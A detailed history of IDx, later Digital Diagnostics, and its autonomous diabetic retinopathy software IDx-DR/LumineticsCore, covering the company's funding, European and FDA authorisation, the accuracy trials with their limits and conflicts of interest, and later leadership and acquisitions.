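# IDx and Digital Diagnostics: the company behind LumineticsCore, 2010 to 2026

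## The founding of IDx, its early money and European approval, 2010 to 2014

Digital Diagnostics is a medical software company in Coralville, Iowa. Michael Abràmoff, a Dutch-born eye surgeon and computer scientist at the University of Iowa, founded it in 2010 as IDx, the name it kept until August 2020. Its best-known product examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye, and gives a diagnosis without a doctor looking at the pictures. The company sold this software as IDx-DR until March 2023 and now sells it as LumineticsCore. In 2018 the software became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). IDx had already been allowed to sell it in Europe for five years.

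### The disease and the test

In people with diabetes, excess sugar in the blood can block the small vessels that nourish the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Some patients notice dark spots or blurred vision, but many notice nothing in the early stages, when treatment works best. Abràmoff explained in Innovation Iowa's *Coralville startup becomes the first FDA-authorized artificial intelligence diagnostics system* that a diabetic patient who arrives with blurred vision has probably already suffered harm that doctors can only partly treat. Doctors therefore advise people with diabetes to have their retinas examined regularly, usually once a year.

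DeWitte, in *Iowa City's IDx finally in the fast lane*, reported Abràmoff's estimate that 30 to 50 per cent of diabetic patients miss their eye appointments because of travel, time and their own physical limitations. Family doctors handle most other diabetes care but lack the equipment and training to examine a retina, so the exam requires a second appointment and, for some rural patients, hours of travel. Gravelle (2023), in *Putting blindness on hold*, reported that only 15 per cent of people with diabetes had a retinal exam as part of their annual physical. This figure leaves out patients who see an eye specialist separately, so it measures something different from Abràmoff's estimate.

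A photograph can take the place of a specialist's direct examination of the eye. A fundus camera takes a picture through the pupil that shows the blood vessels, the head of the optic nerve and the macula, the small central area that gives sharp vision. Retinopathy appears as tiny red dots where vessel walls bulge, larger blots of blood, and yellowish deposits that have leaked from the vessels. IDx outlined its method in *Fully Automated Diagnostic Device Receives CE Certification* (2013): the software ran standard photographs through a series of image filters that picked out signs of disease, added up the measurements and compared the total with a disease index.

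Assistive AI uses such a photograph to advise a clinician, who then makes the diagnosis. Autonomous AI makes the diagnosis itself, "without human oversight" in the words of Digital Diagnostics' *Founder Story*. It can therefore work in a family doctor's office, whereas an assistive tool still needs an eye specialist, whom these patients have trouble reaching. However, an autonomous tool has no second reader to catch its mistakes. It also competes with the people who used to read the photographs. Some of Abràmoff's peers nicknamed him "the retinator", and he told DeWitte that the joke had a serious side because it raised the question of whether he was destroying ophthalmologists' jobs.

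A diagnostic test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. If 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, take a test with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent, the test flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. It clears 720 of the other 900 and sends 180 healthy people to a specialist unnecessarily. When a maker changes the score at which a given piece of software flags a patient, one number usually rises and the other falls. According to DeWitte, IDx leaned towards caution and accepted some false alarms as a margin of safety.

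### From EyeCheck to IDx

Abràmoff traces the idea to his residency in the Netherlands in the 1990s. He asked a patient who had permanently lost his sight why he had not come sooner, and the man said he had tried but could not get an appointment (Miller, *University of Iowa researcher paves way in artificial intelligence diagnoses*, 2017). The story is Abràmoff's own recollection, told while he was in Washington to brief congressional leaders on the value of research funding. But he was pointing to the shortage of specialists years before IDx existed. At a 2005 conference, he put the Dutch ratio at one ophthalmologist to 40,000 patients (Healio, *Web-based screening may be useful in underserved areas*, 2005).

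He had the training to attempt a technical answer. He completed a master's degree in biomedical informatics and a doctorate in biomedical imaging during his medical training, according to the university's magazine, Medicine Iowa. He had also held a fellowship at a neural networks laboratory in Japan. Ophthalmology Management's *Improving Diabetic Eye Care* reports that in 2000 and 2001, while on the faculty of the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, he developed software for diagnosing eye disease remotely.

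EyeCheck, a Dutch screening project, grew out of that work. Primary care clinics photographed their diabetic patients' eyes and sent the images over the web for ophthalmologists to read. Between January and December 2003, the project screened 1,676 people with no known retinopathy and no earlier screening by an ophthalmologist. *Web-based screening for diabetic retinopathy in a primary care population*, by Abramoff and Suttorp-Schulten, concluded that the approach was feasible and that agreement between readers was high. By 2006, EyeCheck was serving more than 15,000 patients a year.

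EyeCheck moved the photography out of the specialist's office, but people still made the diagnoses. Its designers had left room for algorithms to help them. In *Automated early detection of diabetic retinopathy*, Abràmoff, Reinhardt and colleagues later compared the algorithm then in use at EyeCheck with the winner of a 2009 competition, using four photographs from each of 16,670 patient visits. James Folk, a retina specialist at Iowa who later helped found IDx, was a co-author.

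Abràmoff had moved to the University of Iowa in 2003 as a research fellow, expecting to stay for a year. He joined the medical faculty in 2004 and the engineering faculty in 2005. He assumed that if he did the science well and published it, others would put it to use. "That never happened," he told Innovation Iowa. In a 2018 interview with Retinal Physician, he described IDx as his third company, after EyeCheck and i-Optics.

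Most of the record of what came next consists of company announcements and local reporting that drew heavily on interviews with the company's officers. These sources are good evidence for the dates of public events, job titles and what the company wanted customers and investors to believe. They are weaker evidence for how well the product worked, how many people used it and how much money came in, because the company chose those figures and had a stake in them. The University of Iowa's publications need the same care, since the university owned part of the company.

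Nearly every account, including the University of Iowa's timeline, says IDx was founded in 2010. An exception is Miller, who wrote in October 2017 that Abràmoff had founded it "five years ago", which would mean 2012. Miller most likely confused the company's age with the length of its work with the FDA, which the University of Iowa (2017) gave as five years in a release about the same Washington trip.

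Accounts differ on who founded IDx. In its 2013 release, the company named two "principal founders", Abràmoff and Folk. Medicine Iowa credits Abràmoff and several colleagues from the ophthalmology department. Quoted in Carlon's *IDx secures $33M in funding as AI heats up*, Abràmoff recalled starting alone, before the investors and the team joined him. These versions are compatible if the idea and the first steps were his and the others joined early. Gravelle's 2023 profile is harder to reconcile with them because it calls two later executives, John Bertrand and Seth Rainford, co-founders. In a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), IDx (2018) listed Folk as vice president and secretary but did not include Bertrand or Rainford among its officers and managers.

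The same notice lists Gary Seamans as chairman and chief executive and Abràmoff as president. Seamans had spent thirteen years in management at AT&T and had run Westell Technologies, and he already sat on the board of a vision research institute. Abràmoff told Retinal Physician that Seamans was his first real mentor in business.

It is uncertain when Seamans joined IDx. In 2013 the company dated his leadership to 2010, but Neyens (2018), in *Coralville based IDx LLC aims to change health care delivery*, wrote that he joined in late 2011. The company's account was written closer to the event, but it comes from a promotional sketch of its history, and Neyens's date is more specific. The 2018 notice shows that he held the post but not when he took it. Earlier SEC filings would probably not settle the date either, because press accounts based on them count the company's fundraising only from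 2012, after both dates.

### The university's share

IDx was a university spin-out, a company that turns university research into a product. The university usually owns the patents on its researchers' inventions and licenses them to the company in return for royalties (a share of the income from sales) and often equity (a share of the company). An exclusive licence bars competitors from using the patents, which gives investors a reason to fund years of development.

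According to Miller, IDx held exclusive licences to 17 University of Iowa patents and patent applications in medical imaging, machine learning and automated medical assessment. The University of Iowa Research Foundation, which manages the university's inventions, had put resources into the venture and was to recover them through royalties and an equity stake. Marie Kerbeshian, who directed the foundation, confirmed the equity but would not discuss royalties or revenue, so the size of the university's share is not public. The Iowa Board of Regents' *2011 Economic Development and Technology Transfer Report* (2011) lists three new start-ups for the university that fiscal year but does not name them.

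Public money paid for much of the underlying science. Miller put the grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, at about $7 million for the company and the research behind it combined, but did not say how much went to each. Abràmoff also credited funding from the US Department of Agriculture. Kerbeshian told DeWitte that faculty members could develop the algorithms partly because they had access to decades of patient data from the university's health system.

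Abràmoff was therefore both a professor at the university that granted the licence and president of the company that held it. He defended the arrangement as a return to the public, asking in The Gazette in 2018, "as a taxpayer and someone living in Iowa," what people got back for what they spent on research.

### Angel money

Until 2018 the private money came mainly from angel investors, wealthy individuals who put their own funds into young companies. Seamans said in 2013 that IDx had found backers "around the country" fairly quickly because the product was already far along and people sympathised with its purpose. Miller reported about $22 million in angel investment by October 2017. Carlon gave the same total a year later, as did MD+DI's *IDx Moves from Angels to VC Investors with $33M Series A*. All three reports probably got the figure from the company, so their agreement does little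 to confirm it.

Global Venturing's *IDx identifies corporates to raise $33m* (2018) gives a lower total, based on regulatory filings, of $48 million raised since 2012. That includes the $33 million venture round of 2018, which leaves $15 million raised between 2012 and that round.

The 2018 notice to the SEC, a Form D, accounts for part of that sum. Companies file this form when they sell securities privately. IDx reported selling $5,000,010 of securities to 19 investors, an average of about $263,000 each, with the first sale on 31 August 2017. For earlier years, ZoomInfo's *How Much Did IDX Raise?*, a page from a commercial database and a weaker source, lists rounds of $1.4 million and $1.1 million in 2012 and one of about $4.5 million in 2013. Together with the Form D, these make roughly $12 million. The database omits the 2017 sale, so it may well omit others.

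The filings support about $15 million from 2012 until the venture round. Some of the remaining $7 million could be money that angels invested in 2010 and 2011, before Global Venturing's count begins, or money that never appeared in such filings. The $22 million total is plausible, but the evidence for it is the company's own statement.

### Permission to sell in Europe

On 6 May 2013 IDx announced that IDx-DR had received CE marking as a Class IIa medical device. CE marking is the maker's declaration that a device meets European requirements. It allowed IDx to sell the product across the European Economic Area, which the company counted as 31 countries. IDx called the marking an "approval", which can mislead readers used to the FDA, because no European government agency examined the software and authorised its sale.

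European law at the time, the Medical Devices Directive of 1993, sorted devices into four classes of rising risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of a Class IIa device had to compile a technical file, analyse the risks, evaluate the clinical evidence and sign a declaration of conformity. It also needed a notified body, an independent certification organisation designated by a national government, to check its quality system or its products. IDx was already certified under ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for device makers, which was a common way of meeting part of these requirements. The directive did not generally require makers of Class IIa devices to run a new clinical trial before selling them or to publish their evidence.

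The marking is therefore good evidence that IDx had a documented product and an audited process for making it. It does little to support the announcement's boldest claim, that the software consistently outperformed trained physicians at finding disease serious enough to refer. IDx gave no figures and cited no study for this.

Seamans called the product a "doc in a box". Abràmoff described it more modestly as software-based triage, which identifies the patients who need a specialist. The business case was that patients would avoid a visit, family doctors and optometrists would earn a fee for the test, and health systems would save money by catching disease early.

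The first version ran on a small computer at the clinic. In October 2014 IDx announced a CE marking for version 1.3, which ran on remote servers (*Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Software Now Available To Health Care Providers Across Europe*, 2014). Clinics sent encrypted photographs over the internet to the company's processors, which analysed them and returned a result within seconds. Clinics no longer needed computers that could run the analysis, and IDx could later add tests for other diseases on the same servers. Seamans said the technology was "now available for scaled deployment", which suggests that use had been limited in the seventeen months since the first marking.

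It is hard to tell how widely IDx-DR spread in Europe afterwards. In 2013 IDx hoped to sign major distribution partners within the year, but in early 2018 DeWitte was still describing work with IBM to introduce the product there. Abràmoff, however, told Miller in October 2017 that about 45,000 people with diabetes a year were taking the test in Europe and that the number was growing rapidly. He gave no breakdown by country or clinic. If his figure is right, IDx-DR was reaching three times as many patients as EyeCheck had in 2006.

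Authorisation took much longer in the United States. In May 2013 IDx said that FDA authorisation was its next step and that a clinical trial was already under way, but the trial that supported the FDA's decision did not begin until January 2017.

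## The clinical trials and the FDA decision of 2018

IDx designed its software for doctors' offices where nobody had photographed an eye before, so many of the steps in an examination are meant to help an inexperienced person get usable pictures.

### How the test works

The operator seats the patient at a Topcon NW400, a fundus camera that can usually work without drops to widen the pupil, and takes two photographs of each eye. One centres on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula. A program on the clinic's computer sends the four images to the company's servers, where an algorithm checks their focus, exposure and colour balance and whether they show the right part of the retina. If the images fail these checks, the operator gets advice on the problem and tries again. In the 2017 trial, operators who failed three times gave the patient dilating drops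 and had up to three more attempts.

Once the images pass, a second algorithm checks them for disease. It gives the clinic a result in less than a minute, according to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient should take the test again in 12 months. If the images never pass, the result is "insufficient quality". Under the product's labelling, the clinic should then retest or refer the patient, since a cataract or serious retinal disease may have spoiled the images.

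Researchers grade retinopathy on the ETDRS scale, a set of numbered levels named after the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study. IDx-DR is meant to detect level 35 and above, or macular oedema (swelling of the central retina), in either eye. This cut-off follows American treatment guidelines. People at levels 10 to 20 have no disease or mild disease and need only a yearly check.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the second algorithm as a set of separate detectors for the known signs of the disease, which the company calls biomarkers. These signs include bulges in the vessel walls, blood and fatty deposits. IDx trained the detectors on more than a million small patches cut from retinal images. Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, the standard form of machine learning for images, but the one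 for bulges uses an older filtering technique. A further algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one answer.

The main alternative is a network trained end to end. Engineers give it whole photographs, each with a doctor's grade, and training determines which patterns it uses. Google researchers trained such a network in 2016 on more than 128,000 images. It reached sensitivity above 96 per cent and specificity above 93 per cent on two test sets, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*.

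Abràmoff and his co-authors argued that their design was less prone to racial bias because the signs of retinopathy are the same in patients of every race. They also argued that overlapping detectors make the result less sensitive to tiny changes in an image. Both arguments are plausible, but the trial could not settle them because it did not test an end-to-end network on the same patients. Looking for known lesions can also cause errors. IDx-DR raised more false alarms in people under 65, probably because the shiny inner surface of a younger retina can look like fatty deposits.

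The neural networks were added to an earlier version of the system, which already had a sensitivity of 96.8 per cent on a public set of images called Messidor-2. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2021) reports that adding them left sensitivity unchanged but raised specificity to 87 per cent.

### The Dutch studies

The evidence for the product's accuracy in patients comes mostly from journal articles and the FDA's published reasoning. It is much stronger than the unsupported claim that accompanied the CE marking, although people with a stake in the company wrote many of the articles.

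Giel Nijpels of the VU University Medical Centre in Amsterdam led a validation study that compared IDx-DR with three retina experts in 627 patients. The software had a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 89 per cent, according to OT's *DR screening software performs well in clinical tests* (2015). The researchers presented these preliminary results at a specialist meeting in Turin.

Nijpels was also a co-author, with Abràmoff, of what appears to be the fuller version. In *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy with the IDx-DR device*, Van der Heijden, Abramoff and colleagues (2017) studied 1,415 people with type 2 diabetes in the diabetes care system of Hoorn, a Dutch town. Only 898 had images that both the experts and the software accepted. Under a European grading scale, 22 of them had disease serious enough to refer, and IDx-DR had a sensitivity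 of 91 per cent and a specificity of 84 per cent. Under an international scale, 73 had referable disease. Specificity was 86 per cent, but sensitivity dropped to 68 per cent, so the software missed about 23 of the 73.

Both calculations used the same photographs, so the gap between 91 and 68 per cent comes from the different cutoffs the experts applied. The experts' agreement with one another on specific grades also ranged from only 40 to 61 per cent. A weak reference standard can make software look better or worse than it is.

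Image quality was a separate problem. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* reports that human graders accepted the images of 80.4 per cent of patients, while IDx-DR accepted those of only 66.3 per cent. At IDx-DR's rate, a third of patients would have left without a diagnosis. The paper also mentions difficulties with the prompt to retake a picture.

A second Dutch study used a better reference standard, the readings of an independent centre in Rotterdam. Verbraak, Abramoff and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Device for the Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested 1,616 people and found a sensitivity of 79.4 per cent and a specificity of 93.8 per cent for more than mild disease. IDx-DR detected every sight-threatening case, but there were few. IDx funded the study, and all but one of its authors disclosed financial ties to the company, according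 to Physician's Weekly.

### The 2017 trial

From January to July 2017, ten primary care clinics across the United States enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had no visual symptoms and had never been diagnosed with retinopathy. Each clinic picked operators from its own staff. The operators had to attest that they had never photographed an eye, and they received four hours of training before the trial and none afterwards.

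After the test, a certified photographer used a different camera to take stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, covering more than twice as much of the retina as the images IDx-DR analyzed. The photographer also made an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the thickness of the retina. The Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which had long graded images for major diabetes trials, had three readers grade each set of photographs and took the majority view. The readers did not know IDx-DR's results. An outside contractor kept the software locked, so the company could not change it or see the results until the trial was over.

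Of the 900 people, 892 completed every step. The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 of them, and IDx-DR gave no diagnosis for another 33, which left 819. One passage in the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, divides the 73 excluded people into 35 and 38, but the summary's main totals match the paper's.

The reading centre found more than mild disease in 198 of the 819 participants. IDx-DR flagged 173 of these, an observed sensitivity of 87.4 per cent, and cleared 556 of the other 621, an observed specificity of 89.5 per cent. The paper's headline figures, 87.2 per cent sensitivity and 90.7 per cent specificity, come from a statistical model. Partway through the trial, the clinics began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases, and the model corrects specificity for this change in recruitment.

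The trial also measured imageability, the share of people with a reading-centre grade for whom the software could give a diagnosis. It was 96.1 per cent (819 of 852), far better than in Hoorn. Abràmoff told Medicine Iowa that this figure becomes very important once no human oversees the diagnosis. Achieving it took some effort, since only about 65 per cent of participants needed just one set of photographs, and 24 per cent needed dilating drops. Ten of the 33 people without a diagnosis had more than mild disease, so a clinic that ignored an "insufficient quality" result would miss cases of disease.

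Abràmoff and colleagues reported that IDx-DR exceeded its preset endpoints of 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. The measured results were above those figures, but the formal statistical tests used lower thresholds of 75 and 77.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent. The trial is therefore strong evidence that sensitivity exceeds 75 per cent but weak evidence that it exceeds 85. The whole interval for specificity lay above 82.5 per cent.

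Nearly all of the 25 people the software missed had disease at level 35, the lowest level that counted. The software flagged everyone at level 43 or above, including all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced stage in which fragile new vessels grow. It also flagged 16 of the 19 people whose OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula. The readers had recognised only six of those 19 from the photographs.

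For context, the paper cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33, 34 or 73 per cent of cases, as measured against the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, and the 2017 trial did not test ophthalmologists alongside the software, so it does not show that the software outperforms doctors.

Nearly half of the 73 people left out of the analysis had a clouded lens or one that graders could not assess, compared with a tenth of those analysed. Black participants made up 47 per cent of those left out but 28 per cent of those analysed. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but comparing these two shares directly shows a gap much larger than chance would normally produce. The trial found no effect of race on accuracy among people who got a diagnosis, but it offers less reassurance that race does not affect the chance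 of getting one.

IDx funded the trial, and three of the paper's five authors had financial interests in the company. Abràmoff was a shareholder, director and employee, and an inventor on related patents. James Folk held shares and sat on the board. Philip Lavin, who planned the statistics and analysed the data, had received consulting fees. The other two, Michele Birch and Nilay Shah, declared no competing interests. The locked software, the outside readers and a plan registered in advance limited how much any author could have influenced the results.

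The likelihood that a positive result is correct depends on how common the disease is among a clinic's patients. Suppose that 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have more than mild retinopathy. With a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, IDx-DR detects 87 of those cases, misses 13 and wrongly flags 90 people who don't have it. About half of the 177 people it flags have the disease. In the trial, where almost a quarter of participants had the disease, 73 per cent of those flagged had it. In Hoorn, under the European scale, the figure was 12 per cent. A negative result is much more reliable. Of the 823 people who test negative, fewer than 2 per cent have the disease.

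### The FDA's decision

IDx submitted its application on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it on 11 April. The agency had named IDx-DR a "breakthrough device", a status that brings faster review. According to the University of Iowa (2018), the FDA reserves this status for technologies that promise better treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating diseases. The status does not mean that the FDA has found the device to work.

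Most makers of moderate-risk devices in the United States use the 510(k) route, showing that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Nothing equivalent to IDx-DR existed, so IDx used the De Novo route. The FDA created a new category, "retinal diagnostic software device", and set the conditions for every later device in it. Makers must provide clinical evidence of accuracy, show how much results vary with the operator and the camera, and train users. They must also say in advance how large a change to the device would require a new submission.

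To measure how much its test's results varied, IDx had different operators photograph 24 people ten times each on two cameras. The result was the same every time for 23 people and changed once for the other. This shows that the test is consistent, but the experiment did not measure whether its results were correct.

The authorisation covered adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and it applied only to photographs from the Topcon NW400. Using other cameras required more evidence. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a separate trial of LumineticsGo, which Digital Diagnostics funded at eight clinics in 2023. LumineticsGo is a version that needs only one image per eye, taken with a cheaper handheld camera.

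The product's warnings also state that it does not screen for glaucoma or other eye diseases. In the 2017 trial it did not flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with possible signs of macular degeneration. A specialist's full examination might have caught these cases.

The FDA judged the risk from missed retinopathy acceptable because the disease usually progresses slowly, patients would take the test again, and some would see an eye specialist anyway. This last safeguard is weakest for the people IDx most wanted to reach, because they were not seeing a specialist.

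The decision helped competitors because IDx-DR could now serve as a predicate, the existing device to which a 510(k) applicant compares its own, as BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted. The FDA cleared Eyenuk's EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE Health's AEYE-DS later. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* lists both alongside LumineticsCore. IDx also benefited, because the FDA relied on the same 2017 trial to clear a later version of the company's software.

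EyeArt has the higher reported sensitivity. It detected 96 per cent of cases of more than mild disease in undilated eyes, with a specificity of 88 per cent, according to Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy*. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, evaluated AEYE-DS in three trials with more than 1,200 patients. Each company tested its product on different patients, so a difference of a few percentage points may come from the patients or the chosen cut-off. Ranking the products would require a trial that tests them on the same people.

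### Studies since 2018

A randomised trial can show whether a test changes what happens in a clinic, which the 2017 trial could not measure. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports one run in 2022 at an eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, where far more patients arrived than its three participating retina specialists could see. The trial randomly assigned 105 clinic days to one of two procedures. Across all those days, 993 eligible patients with diabetes took the test. On 51 days, patients the test cleared went home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54, every tested patient saw a specialist regardless of the result.

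On days when the software's result counted, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetic patients per specialist hour, against 1.14 on other days, a gain of 40 per cent. The gain came from 331 additional visits that the software completed by itself, since specialists examined about 1.12 diabetic patients an hour on both kinds of day. The measure excludes the time of the staff who took the photographs, and it counts a visit with the software as equal to one with a specialist.

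The clinic did not schedule more treatments on the days when the software made the decisions. Its patients arrived without appointments, and Abràmoff and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings without further study. Digital Diagnostics employed Abràmoff and some of his co-authors, so they had a stake in the outcome.

In Bangladesh the software's sensitivity was 93.9 per cent and its specificity 84.0 per cent. These figures differ from the American ones partly because the software was compared with a human grader who used a simpler scale, a weaker standard than the Wisconsin centre's. They support the claim that the software works in a previously untested population, but are poor evidence that it works better there.

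A second randomised trial, ACCESS, involved young people with diabetes, although the FDA's 2018 authorisation did not cover children. Autonomous AI raised the share who completed their screening to 100 per cent, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. The trial measured whether patients got an examination, the problem IDx set out to solve.

Studies of routine use have generally reported favourable results on accuracy. Seminara reports in *Reliable AI System for DR Screening* that the Mayo Clinic reviewed the records of 1,052 adults screened over 18 months and found no false negatives. This is better than the 2017 trial, in which the software missed one case in eight, but a records review can find missed cases only if someone also examined the patients the software cleared. In *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*,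 Galindez, Wang and colleagues examined the records of 225 patients in New Orleans, 69 per cent of them African American, and judged the test reliable. The group was small, but the study adds useful independent evidence from a population for which the trial's missing results had left some doubt.

Ab Manan, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of IDX-DR for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, pooled 13 studies of 13,233 people and found a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 91 per cent. The sensitivity is eight points above the pivotal trial's, but its confidence interval, from 82 to 99 per cent, includes the earlier figure. Pooling studies with different reference standards can also make a test look more accurate than it is, because experts who grade the same flat photographs as the software cannot see everything that wider stereoscopic pictures and an OCT scan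 reveal. The 2017 figure of 87 per cent remains the better guide to performance in an American primary care clinic.

A correct diagnosis helps only if the patient then sees a specialist. At Stanford, 30.3 per cent of people referred after the AI test followed up at the university's eye institute, compared with 11.5 per cent of those referred after teleophthalmology, in which specialists read the photographs remotely. These figures, published by Digital Diagnostics, come from routine care, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The company also reports that the share of patients who had a yearly eye examination rose from 65.2 to 72.8 per cent at the clinics that used the software.

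In New Orleans, 29.8 per cent of patients with a positive result did not attend their eye appointment. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, a review of many such programmes, attributes better attendance to changes in the whole process of care, including immediate results, counselling on the spot and help with booking. If 100 people with more than mild retinopathy took the test and the software caught 87 of them, about 61 would see a specialist if they attended at the New Orleans rate. About 26 would miss out on treatment because they missed their appointments, twice as many as the 13 the software failed to detect.

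## Investors, leaders and two changes of name since 2018

IDx had relied mainly on angel money, but the FDA's decision of April 2018 made it attractive to professional investors. Abràmoff told MD+DI that about 55 investors approached the company. Its first American customer, University of Iowa Hospitals and Clinics, began using IDx-DR in June 2018.

Company announcements remain the main record of what followed, but insurance claims offer independent evidence of how many patients took the test.

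### The round that was meant to be the last

On 26 September 2018 IDx announced that four investors had invested $33 million, which Carlon described as one of the largest venture capital deals in Iowa's history. 8VC, a San Francisco venture capital firm, led the round. The other investors were Alpha Edison, a Los Angeles firm; Optum Ventures, a fund of the insurance group UnitedHealth; and Heritage Provider Network, a managed care organisation in Southern California.

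Abràmoff said IDx had so many offers that it could favour investors with links to potential customers and hospital supply chains. Miller (2018), in *University of Iowa-born IDx lands $33 million venture capital support*, reported that Abràmoff expected Optum to connect the company with tens of thousands of health care providers.

Such links were valuable because the United States has no national programme for diabetic eye screening. England has one, which screened 2.2 million people in 2017–18, according to Retinal Physician. An American supplier has to persuade health systems one at a time, and each must buy cameras, train staff and connect the software to its patient records.

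IDx planned to spend much of the money on sales and marketing. It also wanted to develop tests for macular degeneration, glaucoma, Alzheimer's disease, cardiovascular disease and stroke risk.

Abràmoff told Miller he expected this to be the "first and last round" of such investment, and that the next step would probably be a stock market listing in 2019 or 2020. He was more guarded with MD+DI, saying the timing depended on sales, which IDx could influence, and on market conditions outside its control.

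The company did not go public in those years. Digital Diagnostics (2022) announced on 23 August that the investment firm KKR had led a second round, of $75 million. Axios (2022) reported the deal the same day, using information from the parties. 8VC and Optum Ventures invested again, but Alpha Edison and Heritage were not named as investors. The other named investors were the investment firms Cedar Pine and Kinderhook Industries, the University of Iowa, and three investors tied to hospital groups: OSF Ventures, Gundersen Health System and Edward-Elmhurst Health Venture Capital.

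The company said it had raised more than $130 million in total. The $22 million in angel money it had reported earlier and the two later rounds add up to exactly $130 million. If the angels put in only the roughly $15 million that regulatory filings support, the total would be about $123 million, unless the company raised other money between the rounds. The announcement shows that experienced investors were willing to buy a share of the business. It doesn't show how well the business was doing, because it mentioned "accelerating commercial traction" but gave no revenue, number of patients or valuation.

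Digital Diagnostics still appears to be private. Its current list of executives and directors, *Leadership*, includes board members from KKR, 8VC and Cedar Pine. Cedar Pine's representative, Stephen Weiss, handles that firm's direct investments in private companies. Executives from UnitedHealth and OSF attend board meetings as observers.

### From Seamans to Luke Miller

Abràmoff, who had been president under the chief executive, Gary Seamans, still held that post in October 2018. He became chief executive in about late 2018. By 19 August 2020, John Bertrand was chief executive and Abràmoff was executive chairman, a role that combines leading the board with some part in management.

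Bertrand came from the business side of health care. According to *John D. Bertrand* (2026), a biography from OraSure, a diagnostics company whose board he has joined, he had held senior posts at Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, and had worked on AI in diagnostics as an executive in residence at 8VC. Venture firms give that title to experienced managers who advise them and often go on to run a company the firm has invested in. 8VC may well have introduced him to IDx.

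Seth Rainford was president and chief operating officer by August 2020. In January 2022 he and Bertrand received the title of "co-founder", although Abràmoff had founded the company in 2010. According to Digital Diagnostics (2022), Abràmoff proposed the titles and the board confirmed them because the company had grown from a maker of eye tests into a "platform" for diagnosing many diseases, which the three men were now building together.

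The title therefore recognised their part in remaking the company, which the same announcement still described as "originally founded" by Abràmoff. But Gravelle's 2023 profile called the two men co-founders without explaining the distinction, and OraSure's biography of Bertrand states that he "co-founded Digital Diagnostics Inc."

Bertrand served as chief executive through 2025 and is now chief innovation officer at PartsSource, a company that helps hospitals manage their medical equipment. Luke Miller, who had been Digital Diagnostics' chief legal officer since 2021, succeeded him as chief executive. Rainford no longer appears among the company's executives or directors, so Abràmoff, still executive chairman, is the only one of the three left in its leadership.

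Luke Miller previously spent twelve years at K2M, a maker of spinal surgery devices. He managed its stock market listing in 2014 and its $1.4 billion sale to Stryker in 2018. That experience would be useful if Digital Diagnostics revived its plan for a listing or looked for a buyer, but his appointment is weak evidence that it intends either.

### Digital Diagnostics and the skin cancer plan

On 19 August 2020 IDx announced its first change of name, to Digital Diagnostics, and its purchase of 3Derm Systems, a Boston company that made imaging and diagnostic software for skin disease (Digital Diagnostics, 2020). It did not disclose the price. IDx had become known for one eye test, and the new name was meant to cover products in several branches of medicine.

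3Derm brought two products. 3DermTriage was a telemedicine system for dermatology that Digital Diagnostics could offer immediately. 3DermSpot was autonomous AI for detecting skin cancer, still under clinical investigation. Staff in a family doctor's office would photograph a patient's skin and the software would make the diagnosis, much as IDx-DR did with the retina. In Digital Diagnostics' *IDx rebrands to lead AI health care revolution*, Abràmoff compared the idea to downloading apps on a phone, in that a clinic already using one of the company's tests could add another.

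The comparison makes expansion sound easier than it was likely to be. A shared system can save a clinic some work on training and patient records, but each new test needs its own images, clinical trial and regulatory decision. In 2020 the company called itself the sole holder of autonomous AI systems authorised through the FDA's De Novo route, but only IDx-DR had that authorisation, while 3DermSpot had just two "breakthrough device" designations.

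Digital Diagnostics also hoped to sell 3DermSpot in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In January 2022 it still described the skin test as one of its two autonomous systems, and in February 2023 Abràmoff told Gravelle that the early detection of skin cancer looked promising. By 2026, more than five years after the purchase, the product menu on the company's website listed LumineticsCore and its supporting tools but no test for skin disease. The company may have abandoned 3DermSpot or still be developing it.

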